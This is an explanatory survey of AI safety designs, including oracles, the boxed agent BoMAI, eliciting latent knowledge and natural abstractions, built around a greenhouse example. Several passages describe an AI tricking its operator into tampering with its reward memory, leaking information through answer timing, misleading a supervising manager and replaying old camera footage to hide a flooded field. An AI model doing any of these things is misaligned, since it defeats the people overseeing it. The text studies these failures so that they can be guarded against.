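They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would get a higher reward by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but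 not on public ones, because publishing a forecast that is correct for the unseen case raises the profit by 30 per cent.

That kind of error is welcome in warnings. If the greenhouse oracle forecasts 2 °C inside by dawn, the manager turns on the heater, which makes the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks, and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

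The design works only for questions that the automatic system can score, and only if the oracle can't manipulate that system. The answer to "will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after every erasure. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in 100 questions, it learns nothing from the other 99. The design also requires that nobody put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

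### Counting bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a fixed list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. A channel of k bits allows 2ᵏ messages, so ten bits allow 1,024 messages, and forty bits, enough for five characters of plain text, allow about a trillion.

A limit on bits also limits how much the oracle can raise the probability of a disaster. Suppose a message drawn at random from the 2ᵏ possible ones would lead to disaster with probability p. Since p is the average over all the messages, no single message can lead to disaster with a probability above 2ᵏ × p. If p is one in a billion, a ten-bit oracle can raise the probability of disaster to about one in a million at most. With forty bits, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. In the stock example, a choice among 1,000 stocks takes just under ten bits, so the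 oracle can make success at most 1,000 times as likely as a random pick would.

However, p depends on the question. If engineers ask which of 32 valves to open, and opening one of them would flood the town, p is 1/32 and a five-bit oracle can cause the flood with certainty. Limiting the number of bits restricts how precisely the oracle can choose among outcomes, but it doesn't limit how bad those outcomes are.

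Bits also add up over a series of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, because otherwise it might give several answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Splitting a question between oracles carries the same risk. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle gains by supplying its half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Designers can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first answer before starting the second oracle.

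People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can make its own forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question suitable when its best answer would be the same even if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely. For example, if thousands of investors will buy whichever obscure stock the oracle says will rise most this week, their buying can make that stock the biggest riser.

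### The boxed myopic agent

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combine a sealed room, a short horizon and a text channel, and prove a theorem about the resulting agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining rewards are zero.

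BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has already given every reward for that episode, so influence outside the room can't raise its reward. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

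The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how rewards work. It might learn a world model in which the reward is what the operator types, or one in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. With the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee good behaviour from an agent in that situation. The same caution applies to every method that relies on such diagrams, including path-specific objectives.

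BoMAI's prior favours models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, by penalising the memory that a model can use to predict events within an episode. A model's prior weight is proportional to βˡ, where l is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world reacts to BoMAI's actions during an episode needs extra cells to represent that reaction. A model that treats the outside world as frozen can compute the reaction between episodes, when memory is unlimited. With β at 0.01, ten extra cells reduce a model's prior weight by a factor of 10²⁰.

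Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) = 1.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. BoMAI therefore has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".
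- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory within an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers some preliminary evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. Larger tasks mostly needed larger networks. The network for a task with 2 variables had 20 units in its widest layer, and the networks for two tasks with 24 variables had 400 and 1,600, but the network for a task with 3 variables had only 8. They found no data on the narrower question the assumption concerns, which is whether a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

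A stronger penalty makes the theorem's conclusion more probable only if the assumption is true. If a model that includes tampering needed one fewer cell than the true model, a β of 0.01 would favour it by a factor of 100, and a smaller β by even more. A stronger penalty may also prolong the mentor's work, because the proven limit on total exploration grows as the true model's prior weight shrinks.

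The theorem also covers only the long run, so it doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible because the mentor can demonstrate the door's effect in early episodes, but they admit that the argument is hand-waving.

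BoMAI can also earn reward for a convincing but wrong answer if the operator doesn't notice the error. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safe kind of failure that people can fix by trial and error, such as by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. In the 2021 version, they suggest placing two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides, with both losing if the door opens early. Another variant drops the reward and aims to improve the operator's forecasts. After each conversation, the operator states a probability for some future event, and BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If the event happens, raising its forecast probability from 0.6 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.51 to −0.22.

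### Leaks and readers

All these designs assume the intended channel is the only one, but a running computer also gives off heat, sound and radiation, and its power draw and response time vary. Timing alone can carry more information than the message. If an oracle may answer yes or no at any second within a minute, it has 120 distinguishable outputs, or almost seven bits instead of one. The designer can fix this leak by releasing every answer at a set time. Cohen and colleagues designed their room to block all known ways for information to cross space, but unknown ways could remain open. An impact penalty has the advantage of applying to an effect by any route, as long as the AI's own model predicts the effect.

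Blocking every leak would still not limit the message's effects once somebody has read it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That defence works against a threat the operator recognises but not against advice that seems good, which is what people would build an oracle to get. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator might unknowingly act as BoMAI's agent.

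A single answer can affect any number of people. An oracle that describes a cheaper fertiliser to one greenhouse manager has little effect, but if ten thousand farmers follow the same advice, they may poison a river. BoMAI would have no motive to cause or prevent this. *Superintelligence 15* adds that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. In the 2012 discussion, one commenter was willing to switch on a correctly built oracle of Christiano's type, but only if access to its answers was limited to a few trusted people.

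### When the channel is a set of tools

Most current agents do more than answer questions. A language-model agent also produces text, but the software around it executes some of that text as commands, which may edit files, send emails, make payments or, in the greenhouse, open valves. The safeguards described above depend on a gap between the message and its effects, and tools remove most of that gap.

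If O is the agent's list of commands, a penalty that takes O as given exempts everything the commands do. It would penalize heat from the processor but not a field that the commands flood. Limiting the number of bits doesn't help either, because a 100-character command drawn from 95 symbols can carry about 657 bits, and an agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session. The counterfactual oracle loses its source of feedback, because a forecast can be right even if nobody reads it, but a command can't warm the greenhouse unless it is carried out. Designers could score erased commands in a simulator, but the agent would then learn the simulator's errors.

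BoMAI's protection depends on every reward being fixed before anything outside can change. An agent with an email account can change the manager's instructions while it is still earning rewards, as can a MONA agent whose step lasts a whole day. The email agent also has no operator between it and the world who could defeat a threat by doing nothing.

Designers can restore the gap by having a person approve each command. *Superintelligence 15* describes a similar option for genies and sovereigns, in which the AI previews its actions before taking them. It warns that such oversight takes labour and may be too slow to compete with more autonomous systems. At one minute per command, a manager who checks 400 commands a day needs six hours and forty minutes, enough time to run the greenhouse herself. Because she relies on the agent's descriptions, they can also mislead her.

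The alternative is to limit each tool separately, with a flow limiter on the valve, a spending cap on the account and a list of permitted email addresses. These limits work without anyone reading the commands, but they have the same weakness as two oracles with five bits each. The manager may reasonably let the agent run the pump and open the drain for cleaning, but if the agent does both at once, the water goes into the neighbour's field.

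## What happens to the boundary when the agent's model of the world changes

A flow limiter restricts the pipe however the greenhouse agent represents water. But a boundary written into the agent's goal refers to variables in its world model, which the agent may replace as it learns. De Blanc calls it an "ontological crisis" when a new ontology leaves an agent's goal undefined. An agent without a defined goal may do nothing useful, but if only the boundary becomes undefined, the agent can keep pursuing its goal without that limit.

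### Two penalties that stop working

Arbital describes an impact penalty that adds up how far a plan would move each atom compared with doing nothing. If the agent adopts a physics that contains quarks but no atoms, there is nothing to add up, and the penalty is zero for every plan. A penalty on every affected variable has the opposite problem, because it reaches its maximum once the agent learns that every action affects everything.

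The table applies both changes to the earlier greenhouse plans, with μ = 0.8. Before the change, R is 0 for doing nothing, 0.5 for heating, and 0.6 for heating plus the scheme against other electricity customers.

| Plan | Score before the change | Score if R is always 0 | Score if R is always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | −7.60 |
| Ordinary heating | 0.55 | 0.95 | −7.05 |
| Heating and scheming | 0.52 | 1.00 | −7.00 |

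With either constant penalty, the agent schemes after its world model changes, even though the designer's formula stays the same. Tests run before the change would have shown a careful agent, but they are not evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

Comparing probabilities instead of histories helps with the second penalty but not the first, because the probabilities are also about atoms. Arbital discusses a distance between outcomes that would be defined in every model the agent might adopt, whether it describes atoms, quarks, quantum fields or coarse blocks of space. Nobody has written down such a distance, and the obvious candidates can fail. For example, in a quantum description, a simple measure might put any two outcomes at the maximum distance.

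Flat prohibitions have the same weakness. An agent that believes there are no atoms will judge that any action obeys the rule "no atom of irrigation water may enter the field". The designer could tell the agent to stop whenever a term in its boundary no longer refers to anything. This errs toward stopping, which is safer, but it works only if the agent notices when that happens.

### Keeping the old ontology

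A designer might instead forbid the agent to change its ontology. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows how this could go wrong for an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that has to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent can count the diamond in any such universe.

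The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, so it adopts the simplest model of an atomic universe that fits the evidence. In that model, an enormous computer made of atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours. A greenhouse agent with the same restriction might protect a field that exists only in the outer universe it imagines. It would never notice the problem, because its boundary would still have a clear meaning in its model.

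Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same external things as the agent's representation of them changes. Designers may not know what those things ultimately consist of or how the agent's model represents them. According to Arbital's article, representation will probably cause trouble long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent may find a more efficient way to model what it already knows. A realistic agent would also use several levels of description at once, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to the article, there is no known formal theory of probability for such mixed models.

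A new ontology can also raise questions that didn't arise under the old one. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Similarly, the greenhouse manager may never have thought about whether "the neighbour's field" includes the groundwater thirty metres below it. The answer depends on what she cares about, so facts about the soil can't settle it. The agent could ask her, but it would also need a definition of "manager" that still works in the new ontology.

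### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In 2011, De Blanc proposed a formula for reattaching a goal to a new ontology, though only for small models with a finite number of hidden states, and he called it ad hoc. The undated Arbital article, however, states that there are no candidate formulas.

In such a model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. De Blanc's procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the opposite direction. For every action x, these should satisfy

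ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ,

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

The products apply from right to left. The first condition translates a new state into the old model, predicts the action's result there and translates that result back. This should agree with the new model's prediction, much as the two routes must agree in causal abstraction. The conditions on A require the models to predict the same sensor readings. A program measures the total mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and adjusts φ and ψ step by step to reduce it. If U was the goal on old states, the goal on a new state is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it.

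De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds a boundary that is not in De Blanc's paper. This boundary forbids old square 3 because a drain there leads to the neighbour's field.

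| New square | Matching old square | Value under the goal | Chance of being forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal carries over, and the agent still walks to the right end. The fit is imperfect in the middle. A step right from new square 3 leads to new square 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50.

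The boundary carries over less well. Whether the agent may enter new square 3 depends on how high a probability of a breach the designer accepts, which the procedure doesn't specify. The right answer depends on where the drain is, and the agent's sensors can't locate it because all the inner squares look alike.

A smaller example, also not from the paper, shows that the map can reverse a boundary. Suppose both models have two states, overflow valve open and overflow valve shut. The agent can flip the valve or wait, and no sensor shows its position. Matching "open" with "open" satisfies all four conditions exactly, but so does matching "open" with "shut", because flipping still leads to the other state and waiting still changes nothing. The boundary "keep the valve shut" could therefore become "keep the valve open".

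De Blanc designed the procedure to ignore labels because two models may name the same state differently. It therefore identifies states by what the agent can do and sense, which makes it least reliable for things the agent's sensors don't register, including many of the things a boundary should protect. He also left open how to handle changes in the agent's sensors, continuous time or space, and large models.

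### Concepts that only the manager has

In the corridor example, a programmer wrote the goal in an explicit model, but a manager's boundary starts as an idea in her head. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a person as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world consists mostly of latent variables, such as trees and other people's happiness, which she infers rather than observes directly. She cares about the actual values of these variables, not her estimates of them. The problem is to find what in the world, or in an AI's model, corresponds to each latent variable, and to say what "corresponds" means.

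Sometimes nothing in the agent's model corresponds to what a person is referring to. Wentworth's example is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. Suppose the greenhouse manager tells the agent not to divert the underground stream that feeds the neighbour's well, but there is no stream, only water seeping through a wide layer of gravel. If the agent plans with her model, it will forecast the well's level badly, but in its own model "the stream" refers to nothing. It could guess that she wants to protect the well, but that means guessing what she would want if she knew the facts, which goes beyond translating her words.

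Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank worlds low if mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings go unreported. A manager who judges plans by photographs of the field would likewise approve plans that damage the soil underneath. She could rank the agent's actions instead, but then she would have to predict their consequences herself.

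*The Pointers Problem* states the problem without solving it, but Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as "tree", refer to patterns that even a very different mind would recognise. If so, a boundary stated in such concepts would be easier to carry over from one world model to another.

### Asking the model what it has worked out

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, starts with a model that already predicts well. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake may look just as good as one that protects it.

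If the predictor correctly forecasts the misleading picture, it probably represents the deception somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from that state, such as whether the diamond is still there. They contrast two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and answers from those. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and answers with that. The table shows each reporter's answer when the greenhouse manager asks whether the neighbour's field will be dry.

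| Plan | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the beds as usual | Dry field | Dry | Dry |
| Flood the field | Wet field | Wet | Wet |
| Flood the field and replay old footage | Dry field | Wet | Dry |

People can supply correct answers for the first two plans but not the third, so both reporters fit the training data equally well. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them.

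Penalising complexity may not favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, but that model has a fixed size, while the translator may need to grow with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor it becomes the more complex of the two. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, because if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may mean reading a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues considered this objection less decisive, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

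Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's prize for solutions relied on rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more truthful.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem is hard. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) used experiments to look for patterns inside a language model that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. Experiments like these can find such patterns in particular models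 but can't give the worst-case guarantee that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

### Finding the field inside a neural network

Inside a neural network, the variables are activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and none of them has a label. To find out whether a network uses a concept such as "the field is wet", researchers often use a method called distributed alignment search:

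1. They write down a simple algorithm for the network's task, with the concept as an intermediate variable.
2. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the variable.
3. They run the network on two inputs and copy the assigned coordinates from one run into the other.
4. They check how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

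A high score in the last step counts as evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Most researchers have restricted the map to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
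- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from them, even if the network never computes it. Because every output is reachable, the map can then output activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm would give.

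Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence about Juana and Kristi. Flexible maps scored perfectly on models with random, untrained weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task, so the fifth assumption may not matter much in practice. Linear maps matched the models' abilities more closely and scored near-perfectly only on the fully trained model.

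Sutter and colleagues' own results limit how much their theorem matters. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing a map on new cases is therefore one way to reject a spurious match, although the researchers don't claim that it is sufficient.

Another possible answer is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. Suppose one direction in a layer's activations separates two kinds of input, and another, unrelated direction changes the output. A linear map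 can join the two into a single variable that passes the test, although the network never connects them. The researchers used this method to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a model preferred a singular or a plural verb.

The researchers found a more plausible false match in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on sums such as 27 + 64. The variable was supposed to record whether the units carry a one. Copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Copying through a slightly more flexible linear map than usual reliably produced such changes. But when the researchers deleted the two coordinates involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so they seem hardly necessary. Other parts of the network may have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the match is false.

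So as of 2026, a match that passes the test doesn't establish that a network uses the concept. Other matches may also exist, since several alignment maps can connect the same network and algorithm (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

This matters to a designer who hopes to find "the neighbour's field is wet" inside a trained agent and forbid plans that make it true. With a flexible map, the search might succeed even if the agent has no concept of the field. With a linear map, the designer may find activations that distinguish wet fields from dry ones but that the agent doesn't use in planning. The designer should be able to expose many false matches by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the agent, testing the resulting variable on fields the search never used, and deleting it to see whether the agent's forecasts get worse.

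These checks all depend on cases where somebody knows whether the field is wet, so they can't cover the plan that replays old footage. A variable that passes every check might still track what the manager would believe rather than whether the field is wet. The designer would also have to repeat the search after further training, since the agent may then represent the field differently or divide the land so that no part corresponds to it.

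## Natural abstractions as shared anchors for the boundary

A designer who wants to build a boundary on "the neighbour's field is wet" needs the agent to have that concept and to keep it as it learns. The agent would be more likely to do so if the concept matched a pattern that every good model of the same world has to represent than if people's concepts were just one arbitrary way of dividing up the world.

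### A rule that changes at a switch

In their example with two laser-aiming AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein needed natural abstractions to exclude a rule that permits a nuclear war whenever the other AI is on. They compared this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2030.

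A rule against complicated definitions works only if the designer has already chosen the right basic words. Grue seems artificial to us because its definition contains a date and an "or". Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, would find green artificial instead. They would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Similarly, a greenhouse agent whose manager has inspected the neighbour's field every week could have learned either "keep the field dry" or "keep the field dry until the new pump arrives".

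### Information that travels

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. It also proposes that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries.

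*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) explains the idea with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon hides the effects of each hair's movement, so the mouse gains nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and also to a dog, a person or a robot nearby. Another example is a turning gear. Anyone who can measure the motion of a small patch and its distance from the axle can work out how fast the whole gear turns, but the exact motion of one atom can't be detected elsewhere in the gear.

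Wentworth accepts that a mind can lack some natural abstractions. In a discussion under his post, he gives the example of a tribe near the equator that never sees snow and has no concept of it. But he claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. If two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, their notions can't be arbitrarily close and still different, so a rough indication is enough to pick out the right one. He adds that people who first saw cells in wood under a microscope learned something new about trees rather than concluding that trees had never existed. A designer would want the agent's concept of the field to respond to new physics in the same way.

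### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. The theorem concerns two models of the same environment, here the manager's and the agent's, that assign the same probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains X₁ and X₂ with its own latent variable Λ, which is inferred rather than observed. The theorem has two conditions.

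- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. By the theorem, if the manager's variable satisfies redundancy and the agent's satisfies mediation, then the agent's variable determines the manager's. This means some function translates the agent's concept into hers, whatever else the agent's model contains.

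To see why, suppose the manager's variable is the air temperature, and the agent's variable doesn't determine whether it is 19 or 21 °C. The agent could learn the temperature from either half of the greenhouse alone, so learning that the north half is at 19 would let it infer that the south half is at 19. But mediation means that once the agent knows the value of its own variable, learning about the north gives it no further information about the south. So the agent's variable must determine the temperature.

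Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the manager's variable satisfies mediation, and she wants a guarantee that covers every agent whose variable does too. One such agent might use the complete state of the north half as its variable, and another the complete state of the south half, since either trivially satisfies mediation. Her variable must therefore be a function of each half alone, which is the redundancy condition, so natural latents are the only variables with this guarantee.

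### One temperature, many thermometers

Suppose a fan keeps all the air in the greenhouse at one temperature, which for simplicity is a whole number of degrees. Thermometers hang in the north and south halves, and each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one degree. X₁ is the set of readings in the north, and X₂ is the set in the south.

Mediation holds exactly, because only the errors remain once we know the temperature, and they are independent. Redundancy depends on the number of thermometers.

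| Thermometers in each half | Standard deviation of their average | Chance that the average rounds to the wrong degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 °C | 62% |
| 4 | 0.5 °C | 32% |
| 25 | 0.2 °C | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 °C | 1 in 1.7 million |

The temperature is a poor natural latent with one thermometer in each half, but an almost perfect one with a hundred in each. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor guarantee, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating the rolls as two batches of 500 is likely to do much better.

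Now suppose the agent has no variable for temperature and instead tracks the heat stored in the air, measured in kilojoules above freezing. If warming the air by one degree takes 1,200 kilojoules, the manager's rule "between 18 and 24 °C" becomes "between 21,600 and 28,800 kilojoules", and the agent can follow it exactly.

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

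H(manager's variable | agent's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once we know another. It is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 if nothing is left to learn. ε_med measures how far the agent's variable falls short of mediation, and ε_red measures how far the manager's variable falls short of redundancy.

They work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was the majority in the first. Mediation is exact, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. By a standard inequality in information theory, the chance of guessing the majority wrongly from the bias is then at most half that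 number, or 6 per cent.

### What lasts longer than the weather

Some variables in a chaotic system persist even though most details are soon lost. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that over some number of steps, part of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest no longer depends on where it started. The lasting part should then be an approximate natural latent between the current state and the later one. We can find it from either state, and once we know it, the two states are roughly independent.

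A toy version has two variables. Each day, the weather has a 40 per cent chance of switching between wet and dry, and the neighbour's soil has a 1 in 100,000 chance of switching between salted and clean.

| Time from now | Chance that the weather is as it is today | Chance that the soil is as it is today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.60 | 0.99999 |
| 10 days | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.996 |
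| 1,000 years | 0.50 | 0.5003 |

Over one day, the soil isn't a natural latent, because today's weather still helps predict tomorrow's. Over about ten days to a few years, it is a very good one. Over a thousand years, the soil's present state is almost no help in predicting its later state, so the soil can be ignored just as the weather can.

This gives a designer a reason to protect the soil over a year and to leave out which days are wet. Dumping salty water changes the soil for as long as anybody is likely to care.

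The choice of time span matters, however. Jenner and colleagues point out that one of Wentworth's earlier results is about an infinitely long chain, where information either survives perfectly or disappears. Most concepts people care about exist at intermediate scales. The speed of a gear matters to somebody a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. They ask whether levels of abstraction are separate or change smoothly from one to the next, and the theorems don't settle this.

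### Natural latents and the nuclear war rule

Redundancy gives a partial answer to Armstrong and Levinstein's problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are what people observe in two distant towns. The either-or concept holds if the AI is off and there is peace, or if it is on and there is war.

| AI | What both towns see | "No war" | Either-or concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Peace | True | True |
| Off | War | False | False |
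| On | Peace | True | False |
| On | War | False | True |

Either town can tell whether "no war" is true, but if the AI runs in a sealed box, neither can tell whether the either-or concept is true, because neither knows whether the AI is on. If the AI is on half the time and war doesn't depend on it, a full bit of uncertainty remains about the either-or concept. So "no war" satisfies redundancy and the either-or concept doesn't, and we can reach this answer without first deciding which words are basic.

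The test stops working if both towns can also see whether the AI is on. Each town then knows both facts and can work out either concept from the other. By the theorem, any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so "war or not, and AI on or off" is equivalent to the same pair with the either-or concept in place of war. The theorem identifies the information two models share but doesn't distinguish a natural label for it from a scrambled one. A designer would still need to find out which label the agent's boundary uses, for instance by testing it with the AI switched on in a simulation.

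### Do separately trained systems converge?

The theorem assumes that a natural latent exists and that the agent's model explains the same observables. It doesn't show that real systems learn such variables, so Wentworth and Lorell rely on other evidence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have sorted the world into a fairly small number of candidate meanings. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Engineers can also merge the weights of separately fine-tuned networks into one that works, which suggests that the networks have similar internal representations.

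*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with image models on pictures and their captions. It tested whether captions that a language model represents as similar belong to pictures that an image model represents as similar. The overlap grew as the language models got better, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

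Jenner and colleagues report that older results are mixed too. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appeared in only one of the networks they compared. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that training runs of the same language model, BERT, generalised differently on later tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

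People don't always converge on the same abstractions either. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators found Western maps drawn from above extremely hard to understand. Both groups had human brains and sailed real seas, but used different tools.

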